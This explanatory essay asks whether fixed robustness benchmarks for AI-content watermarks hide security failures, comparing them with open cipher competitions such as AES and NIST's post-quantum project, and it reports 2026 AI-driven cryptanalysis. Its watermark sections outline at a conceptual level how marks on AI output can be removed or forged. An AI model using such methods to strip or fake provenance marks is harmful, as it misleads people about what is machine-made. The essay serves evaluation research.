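# Do standard robustness benchmarks hide security failures in watermarks? A comparison with how cipher standards are tested

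## How watermark detectors and ciphers work, and what it means to test them

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image, recording or text so that software can find it but people do not notice it. The technique dates from the early 1990s, when owners of films, music and photographs wanted to protect them from copying. AI companies now use it to label what their models produce. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

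A watermark can fail if someone removes it, by accident or on purpose, or adds it to content where it does not belong. Developers usually look for failures with a fixed test suite, a list of distortions or attacks that testers choose in advance and apply to every scheme in the same way. By contrast, cryptographers choose ciphers after designers have published them and outsiders have spent years devising attacks specific to each one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose the cipher for its *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) through a public competition of this kind. NIST asked for candidate designs in 1997 and announced its choice in 2000.

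### How a mark gets into an image

Most recent image watermarks use two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes the common design. The encoder takes an image and a message, a short string of zeros and ones, and outputs a faint pattern of pixel changes. Adding this pattern to the image produces the marked copy. The decoder takes an image and outputs one number for each bit of the message, with a positive number representing 1 and a negative number representing 0. A neural watermark detector is a trained network of this kind that either extracts the hidden message or indicates whether a mark is present.

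Developers train the two networks together. At each step they send an image and a message through the encoder, damage the marked copy with a randomly chosen operation (JPEG compression, rotation, cropping, a change of brightness) and feed the result to the decoder. They then adjust both networks to reduce the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, as well as the error in the recovered message. This method goes back to HiDDeN, a 2018 system with a 30-bit message. Messages have since become longer. A table in *WARP* (2026) lists 100 bits for TrustMark, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) uses Meta's Pixel Seal, which carries 256 bits, in its experiments.

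Training therefore relies on a fixed list of image operations. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, object to letting this list stand in for everything that might happen to a marked image. If testers later use the same operations, they measure how well the training worked and learn little about anything else.

Researchers call marks of this kind post-hoc because they are added after generation. Other schemes add the mark during generation. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A designer can plant a pattern in the starting noise. The detector then runs the process backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise, and checks it for the pattern. Alternatively, the designer can retrain part of the generator so that every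 picture it outputs carries the mark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides in-generation schemes along these lines.

Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Cao and colleagues favour in-generation marks and consider post-hoc ones more vulnerable to distortion and attack, because they are not part of the process that generates the picture. Gowal and colleagues chose a post-hoc design for Google, largely because it is easier to deploy. One detector can serve every present and future model, whereas an in-generation mark ties the detector to one generator, and running a diffusion process backwards for each check takes a lot of computation. They concede that a post-hoc mark always alters the picture a little, while some in-generation schemes cause no loss of quality, though these schemes may reduce the variety of what the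 model produces.

### From decoded bits to a yes or no

A watermark decoder outputs bits for any image, even one that was never watermarked. To decide whether an image has a watermark, the software counts how many of the decoded bits match the expected message and reports a watermark if the count reaches a set number, called the detection threshold.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked images that the detector labels as marked, and the true positive rate is the share of marked images that it labels as marked. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) measures them in a typical way, by using the same model and prompts to generate images with and without the mark, then scoring both sets with the detector.

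Lowering the detection threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A detector that labels everything as watermarked has a perfect true positive rate but is useless, so researchers first fix the false positive rate and then report the true positive rate at that level. The more content a detector checks, the lower the false positive rate needs to be. Fernandez gives the example of Facebook, where users upload billions of images a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean millions of false alarms daily.

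A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a 32-bit message, the length that a 2024 scheme called Watermark Anything uses, and assume that the bits decoded from an unmarked image behave like fair coin tosses. All 2^32 strings of 32 bits (about 4.29 billion) are then equally likely, and the false positive rate is the fraction of them that happen to agree with the message in enough places. *CLaW* (2026) gives the formula for a message of K bits and a threshold of m matches:

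FPR(m) = [C(K, m) + C(K, m+1) + … + C(K, K)] / 2^K

Here C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the K bits match. For 32 bits the formula gives these values:

| Matches required | Strings that qualify by chance | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15,033,173 | 0.350% |
| 25 | 4,514,873 | 0.105% |
| 26 | 1,149,017 | 0.027% |
| 27 | 242,825 | 0.006% |

A threshold of 25 matching bits narrowly misses the 0.1% limit, so the detector requires 26, which allows up to six wrong bits in a marked image. If an edit flips each bit independently with a probability of 10%, about 96% of marked images still pass. If the probability is 20%, only about 54% pass. Detection rates can therefore change little under moderate damage and then drop quickly as the damage increases.

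The choice of threshold also changes what counts as survival. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) requires 147 matching bits out of 256 for one of the schemes it tests, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* also uses a 256-bit message but requires 192 matches, or 75%. By the coin-toss formula, an unmarked image would reach that threshold less than once in a trillion times. A watermark with 60% of its bits correct after an edit would pass the first threshold but fail the second, so survival figures from different papers are hard to compare unless the false positive rates match.

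The coin-toss assumption needs checking too. If a decoder's outputs on unmarked images favour certain values or are correlated with each other, the calculated rate will be wrong. Gowal and colleagues consider low rates based on such assumptions misleading and measure theirs on large sets of unmarked images. Lee and Cho aimed for a rate of 1% with eight methods, and the measured rates varied around that figure from method to method. Confirming a rate of one in a million by measurement requires several million unmarked images.

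Text watermark detectors use a similar count. In one scheme that Fernandez describes, a secret number and the preceding words determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" for each next word. The software raises the probability of green words as the language model writes, and the detector counts how many green words the text contains. Without the secret number, nobody can tell directly which words were green.

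### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A secret of that kind is called a key, and ciphers depend on one entirely. A cipher turns readable data into data that looks random, and back again. NIST's standard defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of fixed-length blocks, with a key that selects one permutation. AES turns a 128-bit input into a 128-bit output, and the key determines which output belongs to which input. Keys have 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES repeats much the same sequence of steps, called a round, ten times for the shortest key and fourteen for the longest.

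Anyone can attack a cipher by brute force, which means trying every key and takes up to 2^128 trials for a 128-bit key. Schneier explains in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* that academic cryptographers call a cipher broken once someone finds a weakness that can be exploited with less work than brute force. An attack that needs 2^110 encryptions counts as a break even though nobody could carry it out, and so does one that needs an unrealistic amount of data or storage.

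*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) describes a break in this sense. It shows how to recover the key of AES-128 with 2^126.1 operations, roughly a quarter of the work of brute force and still far beyond any computer. For more than a decade before that, the best attacks on AES-128 had covered only seven of its ten rounds. Cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on a particular design, commonly starts with weakened versions like these, and Schneier notes that most breaks are extended to the full cipher only later, sometimes years later. The security margin is the gap between the full design and the strongest weakened version that anyone can break, and it gives users a warning before the cipher fails in practice.

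The search also has no end date. NIST reviews its standard every five years, and new analysis or a mathematical weakness can prompt a review at any time.

All this work assumes that the attacker has the complete design. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, set out the principle in an 1883 article on military ciphers. Many people and machines have to hold the design, so it will leak sooner or later, and replacing it is slow and expensive. A key is short, and its owner can change it quickly. The principle also explains why cryptographers can test in the open, because publishing a design reveals nothing that its security was supposed to depend on.

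Most neural image watermarks have no such key. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, argue that publishing a detector therefore compromises the whole scheme, because erasing and copying marks then become trivial. Fernandez suggests treating the decoder's trained weights, the numbers that make up the network, as the key. That describes fairly well what a company does when it keeps its detector private, but by Kerckhoffs's standard the weights make a poor key. Every machine that runs the detector holds a copy, and replacing the weights requires training a new system, while images already in circulation keep the old mark.

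### What the attacker knows and wants

Whether a scheme is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goals. Gesny and Giboulot, in their comparison with Broken-Arrows (an older, hand-designed watermark), rank attackers by knowledge. The best-informed attacker has the detector and can inspect how it works. Another can only submit images and see a yes or no. A third has no access to the detector and relies on a substitute that gives feedback. The least-informed attacker gets no feedback and only processes the image, which they point out is the classic robustness test.

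Attackers also differ in their aims. Removal means making marked content pass as unmarked, for example to present a generated picture as a photograph. Forgery means making unmarked content pass as marked. A forger might want to discredit a genuine photograph as AI-made, or to blame a harmful picture on another customer of an image service whose marks identify the user. A low false positive rate is weak evidence that a detector resists forgery, because it measures errors on ordinary unmarked images, while forgers submit images made to trigger the detector.

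An adaptive attack is designed for one particular scheme, using knowledge of that scheme. Cryptanalysis consists largely of adaptive attacks. A fixed test suite can include hostile attacks as well as everyday edits, but it applies the same ones to every scheme, whether or not they target that scheme's weak point.

### Robustness and security

A watermark is robust if it survives processing that nobody designed to defeat it, such as compression or cropping, and secure if it resists someone who studies the scheme in order to remove, forge or read the mark. Suppose that a scheme always writes its mark into the same small component of the image, which ordinary edits happen to leave unchanged. Testers can compress, crop and blur thousands of marked images, and the true positive rate will stay close to 100%. But someone who finds out which component holds the mark can remove it by overwriting that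 component, with no visible effect on the image. The test results were accurate, but they covered only people who did not know where the mark was.

Gowal and colleagues similarly define robustness as good detection on average over a range of everyday changes, whereas security concerns the worst change an attacker can find. A watermark can have a high average detection rate and still fail badly in the worst case. But a watermark that ordinary edits such as compression and cropping destroy is not secure against removal, because attackers can make those edits too. A fixed test suite can therefore show that a watermark is vulnerable to removal, but not that it is secure.

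Researchers disagree on whether deliberately removing a watermark is a robustness problem or a security problem. Cao and colleagues count it under robustness and reserve security for forgery and unauthorised reading. Fernandez treats it as a security problem, as do Gowal and colleagues. The second usage fits a comparison with ciphers better, since cryptanalysts always attack on purpose. Some testers explicitly separate robustness from security. Lee and Cho, for example, call their seven distortions a fixed stress suite, do not try to optimise against the watermark, and list cryptographic security as something to evaluate separately.

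None of this proves that fixed test suites mislead anyone in practice. A watermark that does well on a good suite might also withstand attackers who study it, and cipher-style testing might work poorly on systems that have neither a key nor an agreed definition of a break. The comparison therefore depends on two questions that need separate evidence. Do fixed suites hide failures, so that attackers who adapt their methods to a watermark can defeat it despite its good scores? If so, would publishing the designs and having outsiders attack them for years, as is done with ciphers, expose those failures?

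## The record of public competitions for cipher standards

NIST turned to an open competition in the late 1990s because a closed process had just gone badly. In 1993 the US government proposed SKIPJACK, a cipher with a classified design, inside a chip that would let officials with a court order recover the key. Since outsiders could not study the design, the government asked five experts to review it, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021), a former head of the NIST division responsible for AES, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their report changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key-recovery scheme, and demand for the products stayed low.

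The five experts appear to have been right about the cipher itself. When the government published SKIPJACK in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for its 80-bit key. But no outsider could check the experts' work when they did it, and Blaze found a flaw in a part they had not been asked to review.

Meanwhile, the existing standard, DES, was becoming insecure because its key had only 56 bits. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key by brute force in 96 days, and a purpose-built machine did it in 56 hours the following year. NIST needed a replacement that people would trust, but Smid explains that it had no money for outside research. Even with funding, it would probably have hired a single contractor and left everyone else out. A contest avoided both problems, because the winner would get the honour of becoming the government's approved cipher and volunteers would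 do most of the attacking.

### How the AES competition worked

NIST announced its plan for AES in January 1997, discussed draft criteria at a public workshop in April and issued the formal call in September. A candidate had to be unclassified, public and royalty-free, and it had to support the block size and three key lengths that AES now has, which NIST hoped would prevent another long argument over key size. Security ranked first among the criteria, followed by cost (including speed, memory and licensing), then qualities such as simplicity and flexibility.

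Designers then submitted full specifications and working software. Some competitions also required them to justify their choices, because an unexplained constant or table could hide a weakness known only to the designer. CAESAR, a competition launched in 2013 for ciphers that also detect tampering, required each team to analyse how someone could hide a weakness in its cipher and to declare that it had not hidden one. A dishonest team could lie, but reviewers could question a poor explanation.

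In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates and invited everyone to attack them. The first round lasted eight months. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) reports 28 papers submitted for a conference in March 1999 and 56 sets of public comments, all of which NIST posted online. NIST's own staff measured speed, ran statistical tests on the ciphers' output and checked some of the reported attacks.

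Reviewers reported major attacks on five candidates: DEAL, FROG, HPC, LOKI97 and MAGENTA. The attacks varied widely in severity. The one on LOKI97 needed about 2^56 blocks of known or chosen text, which is a huge amount but far less than 2^128. FROG had a weakness that affected only about one key in a billion. In HPC, one 128-bit key in 256 had about a billion equivalent keys that encrypt in exactly the same way. Reviewers also found that a 192-bit key in DEAL gave no more security than a 128-bit key. None of these attacks would have let anyone read encrypted files in 1999, but NIST decided that none of the five was a strong candidate. They were also among the slowest, which made the decision easier.

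NIST dropped five more candidates because of their overall profile and kept MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Its review team considered ranking the candidates numerically but decided against it, partly because reviewers had reported some candidates as broken while nobody had submitted a security analysis of others. If a cipher had no reported breaks, it could therefore have resisted attack, or few people could have tried to break it.

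### Judging the security margin

Nobody had found a serious weakness in the five finalists, so NIST had to estimate how close each one was to being broken. Adding rounds to a cipher makes many attacks harder. Nechvatal and colleagues therefore compare the number of rounds in the full cipher with the minimum needed for security. If a cipher needs 10 rounds and has 12, its security margin is 20%.

Nobody knows the true minimum. One method uses the largest number of rounds that anyone has attacked. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, proposed adding two rounds to such a figure to allow for better attacks. Critics questioned the allowance, and Nechvatal and colleagues objected that the scheme mixed educated guesses with established results. Biham's minimum was 17 rounds for Serpent, which has 32, and 8 for Rijndael, which has 10 with a 128-bit key. By the formula above, Serpent's margin was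 88% and Rijndael's 25%. Neither figure accounts for attacks that work regardless of the number of rounds.

After a second round of review, NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000. In *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) judged Serpent's security margin high and Rijndael's adequate, and criticized Serpent only for its performance. Security came first in the published criteria, but once two ciphers seemed secure enough, speed counted for more than extra margin. Later designers therefore had reason to use enough rounds to resist attack, but not so many that their cipher lost on speed.

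Cryptographers went on attacking AES after NIST chose it, and the theoretical break by Bogdanov and colleagues came more than ten years later.

Later competitions narrowed their fields in much the same way:

| Competition | What it was choosing | Period | Designs left at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | A block cipher | 1998–2000 | 15, 5, 1 |
| eSTREAM | Stream ciphers, which encrypt a continuous flow of data | 2005–2008 | 34, 27, 16, 8 (later 7) |
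| SHA-3 | A hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint | 2008–2012 | 51, 14, 5, 1 |
| NIST post-quantum project | Encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers | 2017–2022 | 69, 26, 15, then 4 chosen and 4 kept for more study |

European researchers ran eSTREAM and NIST ran the other three. Scrutiny was uneven in these competitions too. When NIST picked the hash function Keccak as SHA-3, it acknowledged that the rival designs BLAKE, Grøstl and Skein had received somewhat deeper analysis. It valued Keccak partly because its structure was completely different from the existing standard's, so one discovery would be less likely to break both.

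### How often candidates fail

Attackers publicly broke five of the 15 AES candidates within 12 months. The post-quantum project offers a larger sample. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked which of the project's 69 first-round submissions had failed by November 2023.

Bernstein's definition of "broken" follows NIST's minimum requirement. A submission counts as broken if published work shows that its smallest proposed version is easier to break than AES-128, which NIST estimated would take about 2^143 basic operations to break. An attack on a later revision counts only if it also works on the original 2017 design. Bernstein treats a design as unbroken when the literature leaves the cost of an attack unclear, so the true failure rates could be much higher.

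| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken by the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST's list for the second round has 26 entries. Bernstein's count differs because he counts merged designs separately and leaves out two entries that were new versions of broken designs.

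Attackers broke 21 designs during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. They demonstrated attacks on 14 of them and only estimated the computation needed to break the rest. One attack recovered a secret in less than a minute. By contrast, Bernstein counts EMBLEM as broken because an attack on it would take an estimated 2^136 operations, slightly below the limit. Some of the attackers had entered competing designs. Bernstein was one of them and helped break four other designs, which gives Bernstein a stake in the results, but the paper lists the attack behind each classification so that others can check it.

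These figures are evidence that open attack finds failures. Each team had submitted a full design with a stated security target, and within the first round outsiders showed that nearly a third of the designs missed their targets. But survival did not guarantee security, since a quarter of the surviving designs failed over the next five years.

The value of NIST's selection is harder to judge. The designs it picked for the second round failed more often than the ones it passed over. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would have done this badly less than 1% of the time, and suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs that were also weaker. But the calculation assumes that each design fails independently, which Bernstein points out is wrong. Four of the ten selected designs that failed used similar mathematics and were broken together. Two others were close relatives and were broken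 by a single attack. Counting each of these families as one design would reduce the failure rate among NIST's choices from 36% to 25% (6 of 24). Cryptanalysts may also have spent more time on the designs that NIST selected, which would expose more weaknesses even if those designs were no weaker than the rest.

### What the competitions missed

SIKE, a post-quantum encryption system built on a method from 2011, is the best-known late failure. Its supporters pointed to a decade without a serious attack, and Cloudflare and Google had tried it in a large experiment. In July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of study because of its small keys. A few weeks later, two groups independently published fast attacks. One attack broke the smallest recommended version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Follow-up work broke the largest version in 11 seconds, so choosing a longer key would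 not have helped.

NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, so the process caught the problem in time. The same is true of Rainbow, a signature system that was one of the seven finalists in the third round. In 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a Rainbow key in about 53 hours on a laptop. Both cases show that reaching the last stages of a competition is weak evidence that a design is secure.

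The eSTREAM organisers included F-FCSR among the eight ciphers in their final portfolio in 2008. Researchers then found a very efficient attack that needed only 13 megabytes of the cipher's output, and the organisers removed F-FCSR five months after announcing the portfolio.

NIST made a different kind of mistake in the AES competition. Many AES programs look up values in tables, at positions that depend on secret data. A processor fetches some table entries faster than others, so encryption time can reveal something about the key. NIST and Rijndael's designers considered timing attacks during the competition but wrongly concluded that table lookups were not vulnerable to them. Researchers proved them wrong only after the review period had ended, and the problem still affects some AES software. Adding rounds does not fix it, because the leak comes from the way the software runs.

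### How likely is it that a winner can be broken?

All these cases have the same cause. A competition has to stop at some point, and at that moment every remaining design looks unbroken, including any that someone will break later. Bernstein recalls an earlier model that puts a number on this risk. Let p(M) be the probability that someone publicly breaks a design within M months of its publication, and let p(∞) be the probability that someone ever does. Suppose that a competition lasts 36 months and then picks a winner at random from the designs that are still unbroken. The probability that the winner is breakable is

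[p(∞) − p(36)] / [1 − p(36)]

The top line is the share of designs that are breakable but unbroken by month 36. The bottom line is the share still in the competition.

Imagine 1,000 designs, of which attackers break 100 within 3 years of publication and another 10 over the next 12 years. The 900 designs that survive the competition then include at least 10 breakable ones, so the winner has at least a 1.1% chance of being breakable. Cryptographers normally worry about far smaller risks, such as a one in 2^64 chance of choosing a weak key.

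The 1,000 designs are made up, but the post-quantum project provides real numbers for a similar calculation. Of the 48 designs that survived its first round, 12 later failed, so a survivor picked at random would have had a 25% chance of failing by November 2023. That figure is probably too pessimistic for a new block cipher, because cryptographers have had decades of practice with block ciphers, while several post-quantum submissions relied on mathematics that few people had studied. Later rounds also remove more weak designs. On the other hand, the model rests on the optimistic assumption that the public eventually finds every attack an adversary could find.

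An adversary might also find an attack first and keep it secret. In 2004, researchers publicly broke the collision resistance of MD5, a hash function from 1992, by finding two different inputs that produce the same fingerprint. In 2012, analysts discovered that the Flame spyware had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010, using a variant of the attack that had not been publicly known.

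Picking the fastest surviving design instead of a random one could make the winner more likely to have an undiscovered weakness. This would happen if fast designs tend to have weaknesses that take longer to find. Nobody has collected the data to show whether they do.

More time would help, but the shortage of experts who can do this kind of analysis and are willing to publish it may matter more. A competition may attract some of them, but it also leads to dozens of new designs, so each design could get less attention than it would have without the competition. Eliminating weak candidates concentrates effort on the rest. Even so, members of NESSIE, a European project that evaluated ciphers at about the same time, complained during the AES competition that the work on the five finalists had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on DES.

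Organisers can respond by setting simpler security goals, asking experts which lines of attack nobody has tried yet, or extending the deadline. CAESAR's organiser planned for about five years, but the competition took six, partly because cryptanalysts asked for more time.

Competitions may also have benefits. Many experts working on the same designs at once may have ideas that they would not have had separately, and NIST believes that competitions focus the attention of cryptographers around the world. Bernstein knows of no study that measures these effects. The failure rates above compare groups of designs within one competition, so they don't show how those designs would have fared under another process.

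### A standard chosen without a competition

Dual EC DRBG is the usual example of what can go wrong without a public competition. NIST included this random number generator, a type of program used to create keys, in a 2006 standard without holding a competition. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose the constants in its design could also hold a secret number that would let them predict its output. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had supplied those constants. NIST kept the generator in the standard anyway. In 2013 leaked documents described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, whose aims included influencing cryptographic standards. NIST withdrew Dual EC DRBG in 2014.

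Outsiders spotted this problem within about a year because the design was public, but no process required NIST to act on their warning. In a competition, rivals would have had good reason to press the point, and NIST would have had other designs to choose from. NIST's outside advisory committee reviewed the case in 2014, found weaknesses in the agency's procedures and strongly encouraged open competitions where appropriate.

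A public call for entries is not enough by itself, though. DES also came out of one, in 1973. According to an internal NSA history, parts of which the agency later had to release, the NSA worked with IBM on the design and tried to persuade the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Outsiders objected to the length at the time but had no say in the decision.

### AI systems join the attackers

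In 2026 AI systems began to produce significant results in cryptanalysis, some of them about standards that NIST had already published. Two of these standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, came out of the post-quantum competition. They rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a new attack on some problems of this type. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude found the attack.

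Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published their verdict on the same day in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and does not currently threaten the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even against their smallest versions, it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The attack matters because it shows that making each structured component of such a system larger would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than people had believed. Both standards keep the size of each component fixed and add more components instead, so the result does not directly apply to them.

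The group nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, using the highest security level each application can support, and standardising more systems based on different mathematics. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Some of Anthropic's results were good news for lattice cryptography. It reported no better attack using ordinary computers on the mainstream systems, and no better quantum attack on those that use lattices without special structure. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Competitions have rarely produced that information. In the AES competition, NIST often could not tell whether a candidate was strong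 or had simply received little analysis, and a record of failed attacks would have helped.

A second set of findings is still mostly secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. Each company made its discovery during tests of models it had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods themselves, so they were there from the start. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

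Neither company named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects clues from other experts, several of which point to elliptic-curve cryptography, a family of public-key systems used across the web. Nothing in the official statements points to AES. But if the clues are right, some widely used and heavily studied systems had weaknesses that human experts had not publicly found in decades of work.

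This changes how much a long record of survival is worth. When cryptographers say that a cipher has withstood 20 years of attack, they mean attack by the people who were available during those years. AI systems could ease the shortage of experts that has limited every competition so far, and they could help both find and check results. CIRG used AI models to estimate the resources Anthropic's attack would need. An old standard may therefore need a new evaluation even if it has not changed.

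It is unclear whether the public will benefit from the extra attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI write in their statement that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but they are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In a Reuters report of 6 December, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see important findings first. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

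## A fixed test suite tried on ciphers: NIST's randomness tests of the AES candidates

In the AES competition, NIST also ran a fixed suite of statistical tests on the output of all 15 candidates while outsiders looked for attacks on them. This was in effect an unplanned experiment comparing the two kinds of testing, because the same designs went through both.

The tests checked whether each cipher's output looked random, as it should to anyone without the key. An attacker might be able to exploit a visible pattern.

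### How the tests worked

*Randomness Testing of the Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Algorithms* (Soto, 1999) describes how NIST used each cipher to prepare nine kinds of data, always with 128-bit keys, for a total of 135 data sets. Some kinds used inputs or keys that were almost all zeros or almost all ones. For two others, NIST changed a single bit of the key or the input, encrypted again and recorded which output bits changed. In a good cipher, about half of the output bits change, in no predictable pattern. Another kind used random inputs and random keys.

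NIST divided each data set into 128, 300 or 384 sequences of about a million bits and applied 59 or 187 tests to every sequence. One test compared the number of zeros and ones. Others looked for patterns that occurred too often or checked whether the sequence could be compressed.

Even a perfectly random sequence sometimes looks odd. Soto used a significance level of 1%, at which each test should reject about one truly random sequence in 100. A cipher was suspect only if a test rejected clearly more sequences than that. For s sequences and a significance level α, the limit was

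s × [α + 3 × √(α(1 − α)/s)]

With 128 sequences and α = 0.01, the limit was 4.66 rejections, so five or more were flagged. With 384 sequences, the limit was 9.69, so ten or more were flagged. Each cipher went through 787 combinations of test and data set, so a good cipher could easily go slightly over the limit in at least one of them by chance.

### The results beside the attacks

Nine ciphers showed no deviation from randomness, HPC clearly failed, and Soto called the results for the other five inconclusive. The table shows these results next to the attacks that Nechvatal and colleagues list in their report on the first round.

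| Cipher | Randomness tests | Attacks reported in the first round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOKI97 | No deviation | Major: needs about 2^56 known or chosen blocks | Dropped |
| MAGENTA | No deviation | Major: needs about 2^64 chosen blocks | Dropped |
| DEAL | Inconclusive | Major: 192-bit keys no stronger than 128-bit keys | Dropped |
| FROG | Inconclusive | Major: works on about one key in a billion | Dropped |
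| HPC | Failed | Major: one key in 256 has about a billion equivalents | Dropped |
| CRYPTON | Inconclusive | Lesser: some weak 256-bit keys; attack on 6 of 12 rounds | Dropped |
| DFC | No deviation | Lesser: attack on 6 of 8 rounds | Dropped |
| E2 | No deviation | Lesser: attacks on 9 and 10 of 12 rounds | Dropped |
| SAFER+ | No deviation | Lesser: attacks on 256-bit keys | Dropped |
| CAST-256 | No deviation | None | Dropped |
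| MARS | No deviation | None | Finalist |
| RC6 | Inconclusive | None | Finalist |
| Rijndael | No deviation | None | Became AES |
| Serpent | No deviation | None | Finalist |
| Twofish | Inconclusive | None | Finalist |

The tests failed most clearly on LOKI97 and MAGENTA, which both had clean results even though NIST itself verified the attacks on them. If NIST had chosen which ciphers to advance by these results alone, it would have kept these two and dropped RC6 and Twofish.

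The inconclusive results were mostly noise. DEAL's only flag came from a test that rejected 4 of 76 sequences when the limit was 3, and FROG's came from 4 rejections out of 71. Soto warns that this test, which could use only some of the sequences, may wrongly flag good data when few are left. After further simulations, Soto also treated the flags on RC6 and Twofish as statistical anomalies. *On the Statistical Testing of RC6*, by Jonsson, Larsson and Robshaw, responded to NIST's report with separate statistical tests of RC6, which came from RSA Laboratories.

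Some of the flags could not have revealed a weakness. DEAL's flag, and one each for CRYPTON and Twofish, came from data generated with random inputs. A block cipher with a fixed key only permutes the possible blocks, so random inputs give equally random outputs, however weak the cipher is. Even a program that returned its input unchanged would pass. In *Now it's personal*, a mailing-list message, John Kelsey (2014), one of Twofish's designers, recalled NIST running tests on the candidates that "didn't make sense" and gave this one as an example.

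### Where the tests were right

When NIST changed single bits of HPC's key, nine tests each rejected between 29 and 92 of the 384 sequences, against a limit of 9. These failures came from a real flaw in HPC, which has equivalent keys (different keys that produce the same output). If changing one bit turns a key into one of its equivalents, the output stays the same, so the recorded difference is a block of zeros.

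The numbers fit this explanation well. Each sequence came from 64 random keys, so if one key in 256 is weak, about 22% of the sequences should include at least one weak key. The two tests with the most rejections rejected 24% of the sequences.

Even so, cryptanalysts published the problem first. David Wagner presented HPC's equivalent keys at a conference in March 1999. Soto's report, published six months later, cites subsequent work on the same weakness and describes NIST's results as support for it. D'Halluin, Bijnens and colleagues calculated in *Equivalent Keys of HPC* that an attacker could find a weak key after about 2^89 trials on average, instead of 2^127. The statistical tests could reveal a flaw in how HPC used its keys, but they could not measure how serious it was in this way.

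### Why clean output can hide a weak cipher

MAGENTA's designers had run their own statistical tests. In *The MAGENTA Block Cipher Algorithm*, Jacobson and Huber (1998) report that even highly patterned inputs produced output they could not distinguish from random blocks in their tests. They also considered the standard types of cryptanalysis and found no practical attack. They expected breaking the cipher with a 128-bit key to take about 2^127 operations.

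Deutsche Telekom presented its submission, MAGENTA, on 20 August 1998. People at the conference had not seen the design before that day. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), dated the same day, describes an attack that needs 2^64 chosen blocks and 2^64 steps of analysis. Another version needs only 2^33 known blocks but 2^97 steps. Four of the six attackers had helped design Serpent or Twofish, so they had a reason to look hard at a rival.

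The attack exploits the order in which MAGENTA uses the two halves of its key. It works on any cipher with the same structure and key order, whatever function the cipher applies in each round, even a perfectly random one. Making MAGENTA's output look more random would therefore not have fixed the cipher.

Biham and colleagues also point out that anyone who can encrypt with a MAGENTA key can decrypt with it too, without learning the key. Jacobson and Huber had described the underlying symmetry in their submission. A tester who knew about the symmetry could have confirmed it with one extra encryption, but NIST's suite had no test for it because there was no reason to test the other candidates for it.

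A cryptanalyst who knows how a cipher's rounds work can guess part of the key, undo some of the encryption and look for a pattern in the middle of the cipher. If the pattern appears, the guess was probably right. The remaining rounds may scramble the pattern until the finished output shows no trace of it. NIST's tests examined only the finished output and made no use of the cipher's design.

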